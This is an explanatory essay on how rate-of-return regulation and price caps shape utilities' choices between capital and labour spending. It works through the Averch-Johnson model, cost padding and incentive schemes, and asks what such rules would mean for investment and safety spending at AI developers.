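# How rate-of-return regulation affects investment and safety spending, and what it would do to AI developers

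## How regulators set a utility's prices and profits

Rate-of-return regulation is a way of setting a monopoly's prices. A public commission adds up what the firm needs to spend in a year, adds a permitted profit on the capital its investors have put in, and sets prices that should bring in the total. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) reports that companies regulated this way serve about three quarters of electricity and gas customers in the United States. Some people have proposed treating the developers of advanced AI as utilities too, which raises the question of what those developers would earn their profit by doing under such regulation.

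The usual reason for tolerating a utility's monopoly is that a second set of poles and wires down the same street would add greatly to the cost of supplying it and bring the residents no more electricity. Economists call this a natural monopoly, an industry in which fixed costs are high and the average cost of a unit falls as the firm sells more. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, an essay on electricity regulation, describes the bargain that American states struck with these companies. Each company gets a territory to itself, and in exchange it must serve everyone there and submit its prices and investments to the commission. A government that regulated AI developers' returns would be applying a pricing rule made for monopolies to companies that have rivals.

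### The revenue requirement

The figure at the centre of the system is the revenue requirement, the yearly revenue that a commission allows. The formula in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of American utility commissioners, comes to this:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (s × rate base)

The rate base is the capital on which the firm may earn a return, mostly plant in service, valued at its original cost less depreciation. The allowed return, s, is the percentage the commission lets the firm earn on the rate base. Customers pay each year's depreciation as a cost, and that amount is also subtracted from the rate base, so they pay a return only on what remains. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018), a guide to the practice, describes depreciation as the return *of* capital to investors and the allowed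 return as the return *on* it.

In an example from Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, a company with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8% may collect $800 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. The other figures below are invented to complete the calculation.

| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Return: 8% of $10 billion | $800 million |
| Operating costs | $1,500 million |
| Depreciation | $400 million |
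| Taxes | $200 million |
| Revenue requirement | $2,900 million |
| Expected sales | 20 billion kilowatt-hours |
| Average price | 14.5 cents per kilowatt-hour |

American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* calls setting prices "one big division problem", in which costs are divided by sales. The commission authorises the 8% return but does not guarantee it. The company earns less if customers buy less than forecast or costs are higher than expected.

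If this company builds nothing next year, depreciation reduces its rate base to $9.6 billion and its return falls by $32 million. To keep its profit from falling, the company has to invest $400 million a year in new plant, whether or not its customers want more electricity.

### The rate case and regulatory lag

Commissions decide these figures in a rate case, the proceeding in which a regulator reviews a utility's costs and sets its prices. As in a trial, the company files its proposal, opponents file testimony and rebuttals, and lawyers cross-examine the witnesses. The losing side can ask for reconsideration and then go to court. Many cases end in a settlement instead. To limit what the parties must argue over, the commission uses the costs and sales of a test year, a single twelve-month period, past or future, to represent all the years in which the prices will apply.

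The Iowa Utilities Commission's *Subsequent Proceeding Final Decision and Order* (2026) shows how long a case can take. Interstate Power and Light applied for new electricity and gas prices in October 2023. The parties included the state's consumer advocate, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a union of electrical workers. The company settled with the consumer advocate and a group of business customers in June 2024, and the new prices took effect that October, about a year after the application. Because the test year was in the future, Iowa law required a further proceeding after the new prices had been in force for a year, which the commission decided in August 2026.

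Between rate cases, a utility's prices mostly stay fixed while its costs change. Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a firm's costs and the next change in its regulated prices, and it has a large effect on how firms behave. If the company in the example finds a way to run on $1,450 million a year instead of $1,500 million, it keeps the $50 million a year until the next rate case. If it hires more inspectors between rate cases, their wages reduce its profit until then. The company also has some control over the length of the lag. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities wait longer to seek new rates when the allowed return is favourable to them.

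Commissions shorten the lag for some costs, most commonly fuel. Since the 1960s and 1970s, many states have let utilities adjust their prices by formula when fuel costs change. This is called pass-through, which means recovering an operating cost from customers with no profit added. Similar devices, called riders or trackers, cover storm repairs and pipe replacement, among other costs, and those that pay for equipment can include a return on it. NARUC's manual concedes that a company that is sure of recovering an expense has less reason to control it, and may build more than it otherwise would.

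Other regulators deliberately lengthen the lag before prices are reset. A price cap limits a firm's prices for several years, usually letting them rise each year by inflation minus an efficiency factor X, and the firm keeps what it saves by cutting costs. Performance-based ratemaking ties part of a utility's revenue to measured results such as outages or injuries.

### Prudence, usefulness and disallowance

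A commission can refuse to let a company recover a cost that it judges imprudent or not useful to customers. This refusal is called a disallowance, and shareholders then bear the cost. According to *Electricity Regulation in the US*, commissions generally treat ordinary operating expenses as necessary and prudent unless somebody shows otherwise. Most commissions do not let companies recover spending on lobbying, charitable gifts or advertising that only promotes the company's image.

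Regulators apply two tests to a utility's capital investments, and an investment can pass one but fail the other. In a prudence review, they ask whether spending the money was reasonable given what managers knew at the time. Under the "used and useful" test, they add an asset to the rate base only if it is now serving customers.

The two tests, whether a utility's spending was prudent and whether the plant is used and useful, conflicted in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). In 1967 Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined a venture to build seven nuclear units. By 1980 the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power, and the partners cancelled four of the units. Duquesne had spent about $35 million on those four. Pennsylvania's utility commission found that every decision had been reasonable, including the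 decision to cancel. In December 1982 a new state law barred utilities from charging customers for plant that was not used and useful. In January 1983 the commission nevertheless let Duquesne recover the money over ten years, and it stood by that order when the state's consumer advocate objected. The commission read the law as keeping the cancelled plants out of the rate base but still allowing the company to recover what it had spent. Pennsylvania's highest court read the law as forbidding any recovery, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result, which left Duquesne's shareholders with a loss on decisions the commission had found reasonable.

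The loss was only about 0.4% of the company's yearly revenue, but the choice of test matters more because it determines who pays for a bad forecast. Under a pure prudence rule, customers pay for a sensible mistake, so the company risks little by building too early or too much. A strict "used and useful" rule puts the loss on shareholders, who will want a higher return for bearing it. The Court supposed in a footnote that Pennsylvania's commission had already adjusted the return on equity for this risk. *Shedding Light on Duquesne* (Cudahy, 1991), a federal judge's commentary on the decision, discusses that footnote, which the economists Kolbe and Tye had also focused on. If the commission did make the adjustment, customers still pay for failed projects, but gradually, through a higher allowed return.

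Regulators also compromise. Pennsylvania let the owner of the contaminated reactor at Three Mile Island recover its investment over time without earning a return on it. For plants still under construction, most commissions let the utility record its financing costs and add them to the rate base when the plant opens. A few let the utility collect a return from customers during construction, which has caused the most anger where the plant never opened.

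The Pennsylvania law let a utility add certain investments to its rate base before they met the "used and useful" test. The investments had to be needed to improve safety or environmental conditions at existing plants, and they could neither raise revenue nor cut expenses. This exemption covered only capital spending, so it didn't help a utility that wanted to hire more safety staff.

### Estimating the cost of equity

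The allowed return is meant to match the cost of capital, r, which is the return that investors require to fund the firm. Utilities raise roughly half their money by borrowing, and anyone can look up the interest on their bonds. The rest comes from shareholders, who are promised no particular rate. With debt at 6% and equity at 10%, an even split gives the 8% used in the earlier example. The split and the 6% are close to a matter of record, but the 10% is not.

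U.S. law sets a standard for a utility's return but doesn't specify a rate. In *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a utility is entitled to the return investors are earning on businesses of similar risk in the same region, but not to the profits of speculative ventures. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the Court added that the return should be enough to maintain the company's credit and attract capital, and that courts should judge a rate order by its total effect, not the method behind it.

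Expert witnesses fill the gap with models. One common method, discounted cash flow, works back from the price of a comparable company's shares and the payments that investors expect from them. Another adds a premium for risk to the yield on bonds. The capital asset pricing model is more explicit:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

Here β measures how strongly the company's shares move with the stock market, and the market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe government bonds. With a risk-free rate of 4%, a β of 0.6 and a premium of 5%, the formula gives a return of 7%. A β of 0.9 and a premium of 7%, which are also plausible, give 10.3%. On $5 billion of equity, that difference comes to $165 million a year, which is why each side hires its own expert. All these methods work best with comparable companies to look at. Utilities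 have plenty of them, but an AI developer would have only a handful, none with regulated returns.

The rate of return, r, can't simply be looked up, so utilities and regulators dispute it, mostly over the return on equity. In the rate cases that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected, from 1980 to 2022, electric companies asked on average for a return on equity of 13.16% and got 12.28%. For the return on debt they asked for 7.43% and got 7.38%. The dispute has sharpened as bills have risen. Indiana's governor replaced the chairman of the state's utility commission a month before it began investigating returns on equity, according to Howland's *Indiana regulators investigate utility ROEs, ‘trackers’ in affordability review* (2026). In November 2026 Illinois American Water asked for a return on equity of 10.75% and got 9.67%, slightly less than it had before, according to Headwaters Wire's *Illinois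 Commerce Commission cuts $53 million from Illinois American Water rate request* (2026). The industry replies that investors will go elsewhere if returns are cut. Aaronson's *Don’t gut the utility model just as we need it most* (2026) argues that lower returns would make the grid more fragile and would not bring bills down.

### Capital spending and operating spending

If the same company had $100 million to spend on preventing fires, it might bury some power lines, which is capital spending, or pay crews to inspect lines and cut back trees, which is operating spending.

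The buried lines are capital spending, so they go into the rate base and earn a return. If they last 40 years, customers pay $2.5 million in depreciation each year and, in the first year, a return of $8 million, of which $5 million goes to shareholders. Over the 40 years, customers pay back the $100 million plus $164 million in returns. If the company pays for crews instead, that is an operating expense and earns no return. If the commission has allowed for the crews in the test year, customers pay the $100 million and shareholders get nothing. Otherwise, shareholders bear the cost until the next rate case.

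Shareholders put up $50 million for those buried lines, and if they could have earned 10% elsewhere at the same risk, the $5 million return only compensates them. They gain from the choice of lines over crews to the extent that the allowed return, s, exceeds the cost of capital, r. If they would have accepted 7%, the surplus is $1.5 million in the first year, and the company has a reason to prefer burying lines even where crews would prevent more fires. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis are among those who find that allowed returns have exceeded the cost of capital.

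A utility can also profit from waste, because a construction project that runs over budget adds more to the rate base than one that stays on budget. Unless the commission disallows the excess, the company earns a return on the overrun. *We Energies customers face another rate hike* (Kiefer 2026) reports that in November 2026 Wisconsin's commissioners limited the utility's profits on cost overruns.

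Under these rules, an AI developer would earn its profit on chips and data centres. It would at best recover its safety researchers' salaries, with no profit on them.

The line between the two kinds of spending is partly a bookkeeping decision, though, and regulators can move it. Hope Natural Gas treated the labour and hauling for drilling wells as an operating cost until 1923, when West Virginia's regulator began requiring it to record drilling as capital. When federal regulators later set Hope's prices, the company asked them to include about $12.6 million of its pre-1923 drilling costs in the rate base. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the commission refused because customers would have paid for the same wells twice. Drilling crews' wages therefore went into the rate base and earned Hope a return only if they dated from 1923 or later.

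## The theory of overinvestment: the Averch–Johnson model

When the allowed return, s, exceeds the cost of capital, r, a utility has a reason to bury power lines even where inspection crews would do the job better. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that a profit-maximising firm in this position would use too much capital and too little labour to make its product at the lowest cost. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect. A year later Stanislaw Wellisz published a similar analysis of pricing by natural-gas pipelines. A pipeline company under a return limit can gain by charging too little at times of peak demand, because the extra demand justifies extra capacity.

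### The firm's choice

The firm is a monopoly that makes its product with capital, K, and labour, L. At a utility, K might be power lines and L the inspectors who check them; at an AI developer, K might be data centres and L safety researchers. Investors require a return of r on each dollar of capital, and each unit of labour costs w. The firm's revenue, R, depends on how much it produces, and so on both inputs. After it has paid its workers and its investors, it has left

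profit = R − wL − rK

The regulator does only one thing, which is to limit the firm's return on its capital:

(R − wL)/K ≤ s

The limit s is above r but below what the firm would earn without regulation. Within the limit, the firm chooses its own prices, equipment and staff. Joskow (2007) points out in his survey *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* that the regulator in this model knows nothing about the firm except its cost of capital.

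Multiplying the limit by K and then subtracting rK from both sides gives

profit ≤ (s − r)K

The firm could earn more than this without the limit, so it earns the most the limit allows, a profit of exactly (s − r)K. It can raise that profit only by owning more capital, so it buys as much as it can while still earning s on all of it.

To find the mix of inputs this leads to, take the firm's profit and subtract a penalty for breaking the limit:

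R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the limit costs the firm. It is the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar than the limit allows. At the firm's best choice, a small change in either input leaves the whole expression unchanged. For labour, this means that (1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0, where R_L is the revenue from one more unit of labour. So R_L = w, and the firm hires until the last worker brings in just enough to cover the wage, as an unregulated firm would. For capital, it means that (1 − λ)R_K = r − λs, where R_K is the revenue from one more dollar of capital. Rearranged, this is

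R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

An unregulated firm would stop buying capital once the last dollar brought in only r. The regulated firm goes further, because the term it subtracts from r is positive. It chooses its inputs as if capital were cheaper than it really is. (Joskow prints this result with 1 + λ in place of 1 − λ, which doesn't follow from his own equations.)

### A worked example

Suppose a firm uses K units of capital and L units of labour to produce √(KL) units of output. Its revenue is 40(KL)^(1/4), so it must cut its price by about 29% to double the number of units it sells. Labour costs 1 per unit, and investors require a 10% return on capital. The firm minimises the cost of any given output by spending the same amount on each input, which means using 10 units of capital for each unit of labour. Without regulation, it uses this mix and earns a 30% return on its capital.

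Under a limit, the rule R_L = w means that the firm spends a quarter of its revenue on labour. The remaining three quarters must equal sK. Dividing the capital by the labour gives

K/L = 3/s

so the ratio is 15 when s is 20%, and 25 when s is 12%.

| | No limit | s = 20% | s = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per unit of labour | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Capital | 3,162 | 5,809 | 12,500 |
| Labour | 316 | 387 | 500 |
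| Output | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Price | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Total cost, including r on capital | 632 | 968 | 1,750 |
| Lowest possible cost of that output | 632 | 949 | 1,581 |
| Excess cost | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Profit | 632 | 581 | 250 |

At the 20% limit, λ is 0.25 and the firm treats capital as if it cost 6.7%. At a 12% limit, λ is 0.75 and the firm treats capital as if it cost 4%. The last dollar of capital then brings in 4 cents a year, while investors require 10 cents.

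Customers still do much better than they would with no regulator, since the price falls by more than a third, but the waste reduces their gain. The model implies that a regulated firm would have too few staff for the amount it produces, not that it would reduce its staff, including any who work on safety. The firm employs more labour as the limit tightens, because it produces more, but at the 12% limit it has 500 units of labour when the cheapest mix would include 791.

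Output rises in this example, but it need not rise in general. Baumol and Klevorick (1970), in *Input Choices and Rate-of Return Regulation*, reviewed the early literature and found that many economists thought Averch and Johnson had proved that a regulated firm must produce more, and with a higher ratio of capital to labour, than the same firm without regulation. Baumol and Klevorick showed that this is false. The valid result is that the firm uses a higher ratio of capital to labour than the cheapest one for the output it actually produces. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes from City University in London, explains that output can rise or fall because the regulated firm has more capital but may have less labour.

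### Why a tighter limit makes the bias worse

In the model, the bias grows rather than shrinks as the regulator lowers s towards r. The firm's return falls as it adds capital, because it has to cut its price to sell more and because each new machine replaces less labour than the one before. The firm keeps adding capital until its return has fallen to the limit. In the table, it reaches a 20% limit with 5,809 units of capital and a 12% limit with 12,500.

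This is consistent with the arithmetic of the buried power lines, even though a bigger gap between s and r there meant a bigger reward for each dollar invested. Lowering s from 20% to 12% cuts the firm's reward from 10 cents per dollar of capital to 2 cents, but the firm has no other source of profit, so it collects the smaller reward on more dollars. The model assumes the firm will rearrange its whole business for those 2 cents, but real managers might not, since every new plant also brings delays, hearings and the chance of a disallowance. The model's prediction is therefore least believable when the allowed return is low, which is also when it predicts the most overinvestment.

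So a regulator can't cure the bias by trimming the allowed return a little, although customers may still gain from the trim. According to Joskow, economists showed in 1971 that some value of s best balances lower prices against a worse mix of inputs. In the example, that value is about 12.9% if a dollar of benefit to customers counts the same as a dollar of profit. To calculate it, the regulator would need to know the firm's technology, its input prices and its customers' demand. A regulator who knew all that could work out the right mix of inputs and penalise the firm for departing from it.

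If s equals r, the firm no longer prefers capital, because its profit is zero however much capital it owns. But it also has no reason to keep its costs down. Bailey and Coleman (1971), in *The Effect of Lagged Regulation in an Averch-Johnson Model*, describe it as indifferent among all the production methods and output levels that let it break even. In the example, it would be equally willing to make 3,000 units with a capital-labour ratio of 30 or 4,000 units with the cheapest ratio, 10.

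If s is below r, the firm loses money on every dollar of capital, and its best plan is to own none. A real utility can't do that, because it has plants it can't easily sell and a legal duty to serve its customers, but it can put off new investment for as long as its regulator tolerates the delay. Investment therefore drops abruptly from too much when s is just above r to none when s is below it, and a regulator can only estimate r.

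### Productive capital and useless capital

The firm in the Averch–Johnson model uses all the capital it buys. Joskow cites a 1973 proof by the economist Elizabeth Bailey that the firm gets as much output as it can from its inputs. It is inefficient only because it combines them in the wrong proportion. Such a utility would spend too much on automatic sensors in order to employ fewer inspectors, but it wouldn't build a power station and leave it switched off. Critics of utilities often call the effect "gold plating", which wrongly suggests that the extra equipment does nothing.

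The worked example shows why buying idle equipment is less profitable than buying productive capital. Suppose the firm kept making 1,000 units, as it would with no regulator, and bought useless machines until its return fell to the limit. With a 20% limit, it would own 4,743 units of capital and make a profit of 474, compared with 581 if it bought productive capital instead. With a 12% limit, the profits are 158 and 250. Productive capital brings in some revenue, so the firm can own more of it before its return falls to the limit.

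The City University notes suggest that the firm might buy useless capital to keep its output down if selling more would reduce its revenue. That can't happen in Averch and Johnson's model, because the firm hires labour until the last unit adds w to revenue, which means revenue must still be rising with output. It can happen where capital is no substitute for labour. If every machine needs a crew of three, and the extra output would sell for less than the crew's wages, the firm does better to buy the machine and leave it idle than to run it.

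Regulators use the "used and useful" test to keep idle machines out of the rate base. The test gives little protection against the waste in the Averch–Johnson model, because the surplus capital is in use every day. To detect this waste, a commission would have to show that the utility could have done the same work more cheaply with more people and less capital.

A utility can also enlarge its rate base by paying too much, as it does when a construction project runs over budget. In *Regulation and Conspiracy* (1965), Fred Westfield starts by observing that an ordinary firm loses profit when a supplier raises its prices. A regulated utility may not, because the prices it pays often help to determine how much profit it is allowed to earn. Paying more for the same generator produces no more electricity, so the overpayment is a kind of waste that the basic model leaves out.

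When Averch and Johnson applied their model to the American telephone and telegraph industry, their concern was that a regulated firm has a reason to enter other regulated markets even at a loss. Suppose a telephone company with an allowed return of 12% and a cost of capital of 10% invests $1,000 in a telegraph service. The service brings in $70 a year after wages, which is $30 less than investors require. But the regulator now lets the company earn another $120 a year across its whole business, so it collects an extra $50 a year from telephone customers. After paying investors the $100 they require, it has $20 left. This works only if telephone customers will bear the increase and the regulator applies one limit to both services. The company may then drive out telegraph firms whose costs are lower than its own.

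Wellisz's point about peak prices is harder to judge. A utility that charged more on summer afternoons would need fewer power stations, so a firm that wants more capital might avoid such prices. The City University notes treat the rarity of peak pricing in the United States as a sign of the bias, but Joskow says rate-of-return regulation can make peak pricing either more or less attractive to the firm. American commissions also have to approve the tariffs, and they may prefer simple ones for their own reasons.

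### Regulatory lag

Averch and Johnson's regulator adjusts prices continuously, so the firm never gets to keep a saving, as a real utility does between rate cases.

In the example, a firm at the 12% limit could replace a dollar of capital, which costs 10 cents a year, with 4 cents' worth of labour a year. It would keep the 6-cent annual saving until the next rate case. After that, customers would get the saving, and the firm's permitted profit would be 2 cents a year lower because it would own a dollar less of capital. If rate cases come every year, the firm gains 6 cents once and then loses 2 cents a year indefinitely, so it is worse off. With interest at 10%, the exchange becomes profitable when the lag is longer than about three years.

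Bailey and Coleman found the same pattern in their formal analysis. When s is above r, a short lag may not change the firm's behaviour, but beyond a certain length, extending the lag reduces the excess capital. When s equals r, the firm loses nothing at the next rate case by having economised, so with a lag it produces at the lowest cost. It also produces more than an unregulated monopoly would.

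Lag also changes the advice to regulators about s. In the example with a 20% limit, the firm saves only 3.3 cents a year by giving up a dollar of capital and loses 10 cents a year after the next rate case, so the exchange is profitable only if the lag exceeds 14 years. A tighter limit makes the bias worse when there is no lag, but easier for lag to correct. A commission that holds rate cases every four or five years and keeps s close to r could therefore avoid much of the waste in the table. A commission that grants trackers that include a return on new equipment moves back towards the continuous adjustment that Averch and Johnson assumed.

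These calculations assume that a firm can give up capital at will, but a utility can't undo an investment such as a dam. Spulber and Becker (1983), in *Regulatory Lag and Deregulation with Imperfectly Adjustable Capital*, studied a firm whose investments are irreversible and costly to adjust. Because such a firm acts before the rules change, it shows the Averch–Johnson bias before regulation begins, but not necessarily afterwards. If it expects deregulation, it may favour either capital or labour. An economist who compared a firm's investment just before and just after a new rule could therefore misjudge the rule's effect.

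### Regulators who watch prices instead of returns

Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and environmental concern*, objected to the model's picture of the regulator. He reviewed American regulation from the 1950s to the early 1970s and concluded that there was no allowed return "that regulatory commissions are continuously monitoring" (quoted in Israilevich and Kowalewski (1987), *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*). Commissions wanted to avoid conflict and criticism, and customers complained when prices rose, so commissions left a company alone if it could raise its profit without raising its prices.

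In this account, the firm's behaviour depends on whether its costs are rising or falling. While average costs fall, the firm has no need to ask for higher prices, so the commission doesn't hold a rate case. The firm keeps whatever it saves, which gives it a strong incentive to produce efficiently, and its return may rise close to that of an unregulated monopoly. When costs start to rise, profits shrink and the firm asks for a price increase. The commission then examines its return and sets new prices. If costs keep rising, rate cases follow one after another, and the firm's situation resembles the one Averch and Johnson described. Joskow expected the overinvestment they predicted to matter mainly in such periods.

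The history of rate cases in Ohio fits this account. Israilevich and Kowalewski studied the state's seven major electric utilities from 1965 to 1982. In the first few years, when average costs were falling, the companies rarely asked for a hearing. Requests became somewhat more common from 1969 to 1975, as costs began to rise, and much more common after that. The early years are better evidence than the later increase, because under almost any kind of regulator, utilities would ask for more money when costs rise. A regulator who enforced a limit on returns would have called hearings to lower prices as costs fell, unless the companies' returns happened to stay within the limit.

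Joskow's objection doesn't change the model's mathematics, but it limits when and where the model applies. An industry whose costs are falling fast might show no bias toward capital for years, although its customers would then be paying for high profits instead of surplus equipment. Statistical tests are needed to find out whether utilities actually used too much capital.

### The risk of disallowance

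The firm in the model is certain to earn s on all the capital it buys, whereas a real utility runs the risk of a disallowance. This risk discourages excess capital if the commission can identify the excess. If the firm sees disallowances only as a general risk to its investments, they can instead encourage excess capital. *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry*, a theoretical analysis published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2009, shows that disallowances can lower the firm's return on investment and so increase the Averch–Johnson distortion.

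In the worked example, a modest increase in the risk of earning nothing on some capital turns overinvestment into underinvestment. If the allowed return is 12% but the firm expects to earn nothing on a tenth of its capital, its average allowed return is 10.8%. The capital-labour ratio rises from 25 to about 28, and the excess cost from 11% to 13%. If the firm expects to earn nothing on a fifth of its capital, its average allowed return is 9.6%, which is less than investors require, so it stops investing.

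The risk also makes the bias harder to measure. If part of the gap between s and r only compensates shareholders for expected losses, the firm has less reason to overinvest than the published figures suggest.

### How much the bias matters

Baumol and Klevorick accepted the central result but doubted its importance. They thought it plausible that other problems with regulation did far more damage than the wrong ratio of capital to labour. The example gives their doubt some support, since the excess cost under the 20% limit is 2%, which a badly run company could easily lose in other ways. The result also depends on what managers want. If a firm maximises its sales instead of its profit, a limit on its return leads it to use too much labour relative to capital, because it treats capital as if it cost s, which is more than r.

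In 2007, Joskow credited the model with a lasting idea, that a rule meant to restrain a monopoly's prices can give the firm a reason to produce inefficiently. But he thought the model was too far from practice. Its regulator can only set s, whereas real commissions audit accounts, hear opposing experts and learn from each case. Its managers always work as hard as they can, but policymakers worry most about waste by managers who don't, and whose companies spend more than they need to on both labour and equipment.

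## The theory of cost padding, price caps and safety spending

Managers have less reason to be careful with money if the regulator lets the company recover everything it spends. Its profit stays the same whether an executive spends a month finding a cheaper supplier or orders new carpets. Economists call it cost padding when a firm incurs or reports needless costs because its customers will pay them. The usual remedy is to let the firm keep some of what it saves, but then it also gains by cutting inspections and repairs.

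### Why managers let costs rise

Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, pointed out that inefficiency is "a free good" to a monopoly that could earn more than its regulator permits, because if it saved the money it would have to cut its prices. At an ordinary firm, a lavish office for the manager reduces profit by a dollar for each dollar it costs. They expected such monopolies to have large expense accounts, short hours and secretaries sitting idle in case somebody needed them. Owners who could keep the money would buy less of these things, since a dollar of office comfort is usually worth less to them than a dollar in cash.

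Oliver Williamson built these tastes into a theory of the firm in his dissertation, published in 1964. He later recalled in *Microanalytic Business History* that he had assumed managers were often in effective control and pursued their own satisfaction, of which profit was only one part. The other parts were spending on staff and on the managers' own pay and perks, according to Machlup's *Theories of the Firm*. This taste for spending is called expense preference. Machlup thought managers could indulge it only where newcomers were unlikely to enter the market and no existing rival was expanding aggressively. A utility with an exclusive territory meets both conditions. AI developers meet neither, though they might if regulation also protected them from new entrants.

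Under expense preference, managers who like running large departments might hire more safety inspectors than they need, provided that customers pay. In the Averch–Johnson model, by contrast, a regulated firm employs too few people for the amount it produces.

Williamson later put less weight on the theory, persuaded by the historian Alfred Chandler's account of how large American companies had split into divisions, with a head office that compared their results and moved money to the best. Such a head office can stop a division's managers from indulging themselves, but it has little reason to if the division is a utility that must pass the savings on to its customers.

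Costs can also rise when managers aren't seeking perks. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that people and firms don't work as hard, or look for better methods as thoroughly, as they could. Employment contracts can't fully specify effort, and nobody knows exactly how much a given plant and workforce could produce. Competition or the threat of failure pushes a firm closer to its maximum output, and without such pressure its costs rise. Economists call the shortfall X-inefficiency.

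Leibenstein compared the small estimated loss from monopoly pricing with the large savings some firms could make by reorganising. One well-known estimate put the loss from monopoly pricing in the United States at 0.07% of national product. When teams from the International Labour Organization reorganised factories in several countries, they often cut the cost of an operation by more than 25% without new capital. Leibenstein conceded that these factories might not be typical. The teams also taught new methods, so some of the gain came from knowledge, not motivation. The better evidence for his view is that some firms in India and Pakistan had gone back to their old methods by the time the teams returned. Few of his cases involved regulated utilities, so they support the claim that pressure matters but can't show how much a utility wastes.

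Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, describes a "firestorm of criticism" of the idea, led by the economist George Stigler. Stigler's main objection was that people value an easier working day, so it isn't waste. Alchian and Kessel had said much the same about lavish offices. The objection matters for measuring a country's welfare, but customers still pay for an easier day that other people enjoy.

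### Sharing costs between the firm and its customers

A regulator can make thrift pay by choosing how far the firm's revenue follows its costs. If C is the firm's actual cost, a is a fixed sum and b is the share of costs that customers bear, then

payment = a + bC

profit = a + bC − C = a − (1 − b)C

When the firm saves a dollar, its profit rises by (1 − b) dollars. With full recovery, b is 1 and the firm keeps nothing. With a fixed price, b is 0 and it keeps the whole dollar. The same formula gives the price of the lavish office: if b is 0.6, an office that costs $100,000 reduces profit by $40,000. (Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, uses b for the firm's share instead.)

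Regulators used schemes of this kind long before economists had a theory of them. From 1855, some English gas companies had to pay smaller dividends if they raised their prices above a base level, and from 1867 they could also pay larger ones if they cut prices. According to Joskow, American economists who looked at these schemes in the early twentieth century concluded that they suited electricity and telephones badly, because demand and technology were changing fast and future costs were very uncertain. The same objection would apply to AI.

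A fixed price gives the firm the strongest reason to save, but a regulator may still choose another scheme because the firm knows its own costs better than the regulator does and gains by pretending that they are high.

Suppose a company's costs start at either $100 million or $120 million a year, depending on its terrain. The company knows which figure is right, but the regulator thinks they are equally likely. The managers could cut either figure by $20 million, but they would want $10 million for the effort. The first savings are easier, so they would want only $2.5 million to cut costs by $10 million. They stop cutting when the pay they would want for saving another dollar exceeds the company's share of that dollar.

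| Rule | Payment if terrain is good | Payment if terrain is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery (b = 1) | $100 million | $120 million | $110 million |
| Fixed price (b = 0) | $110 million | $110 million | $110 million |
| Equal shares (b = 0.5) | $102.5 million | $112.5 million | $107.5 million |
| Choice of a $90 million fixed price or full recovery | $90 million | $120 million | $105 million |

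The fixed price has to be $110 million, because a company with bad terrain would otherwise fail. A company with good terrain then makes a $20 million profit from its terrain alone. Under full recovery it makes no such profit, but no company makes any effort to cut costs. Customers pay the same on average under both rules, and they do better when the costs are shared.

They do better still if the regulator lets the company choose between a fixed price and full recovery of its costs. A company with good terrain can cover its costs with $90 million, so it will accept a fixed price slightly above that. A company with bad terrain would lose about $20 million at that price, so it chooses full recovery. The regulator learns from the choice which terrain the company has.

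*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) works out the general version of this problem, in which the regulator sees the firm's costs but not its effort or its natural advantages. As Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise the result, the best rule for sharing overruns is linear, in the form a + bC. The regulator can't avoid the trade-off, because a smaller b gives the firm more reason to save but leaves more profit with a firm whose costs were low to begin with. In practice, regulators have seldom offered a choice of contracts, and Joskow knew of only two examples, both in British electricity.

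A regulator can also avoid this problem by basing each company's price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere. A company then can't raise its price by being wasteful, and the regulator needs to know less about each one. This works well only if the companies are alike or the regulator can adjust for their differences.

### The price cap

The fixed price became practical policy in Britain when the government was preparing to privatise British Telecom (BT). To control the company's profits, the government was considering either a maximum rate of return or a profit levy that would fall as its output rose. According to a World Bank note, it asked Stephen Littlechild, then an academic, to choose between them. He instead proposed a limit on prices, which he set out in *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (Littlechild 1983), and the government adopted it.

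The cap limits the average price of a group of services. For BT, these were line rentals and local calls, where it was likely to keep some monopoly power. Each year the regulator adjusts the limit by

new price = old price × (1 + inflation − X)

If inflation is 4% and X is 3%, the company may raise a $100 price to $101. The company's own costs don't appear in the formula, so b is 0 until the regulator resets the cap, usually after about five years. X is meant to reflect how much faster the company can raise its productivity than the rest of the economy, with an adjustment for the prices it pays. Joskow found that regulators often chose X in an ad hoc way in early American caps. For AT&T, they took the industry's past productivity growth and added an arbitrary extra amount for customers.

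The starting price is just as hard to choose. Within days of the report's release, Eggar, a member of Parliament, objected that the formula assumed BT was already about as efficient as it should be (Hansard 1983). If a company starts out wasteful, a cap based on its current costs lets it make a large profit just by ending the waste.

Customers tend to resent that profit, and their resentment can undermine the cap. Littlechild later became Britain's electricity regulator and had to reset the caps of 12 distribution companies in England and Wales. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (2024), he recalls proposing unprecedented price cuts. The press thought he should have stepped in before the first five years were up to remove what it considered excess profits. A company that expects a regulator to give in to such pressure has less reason to cut costs.

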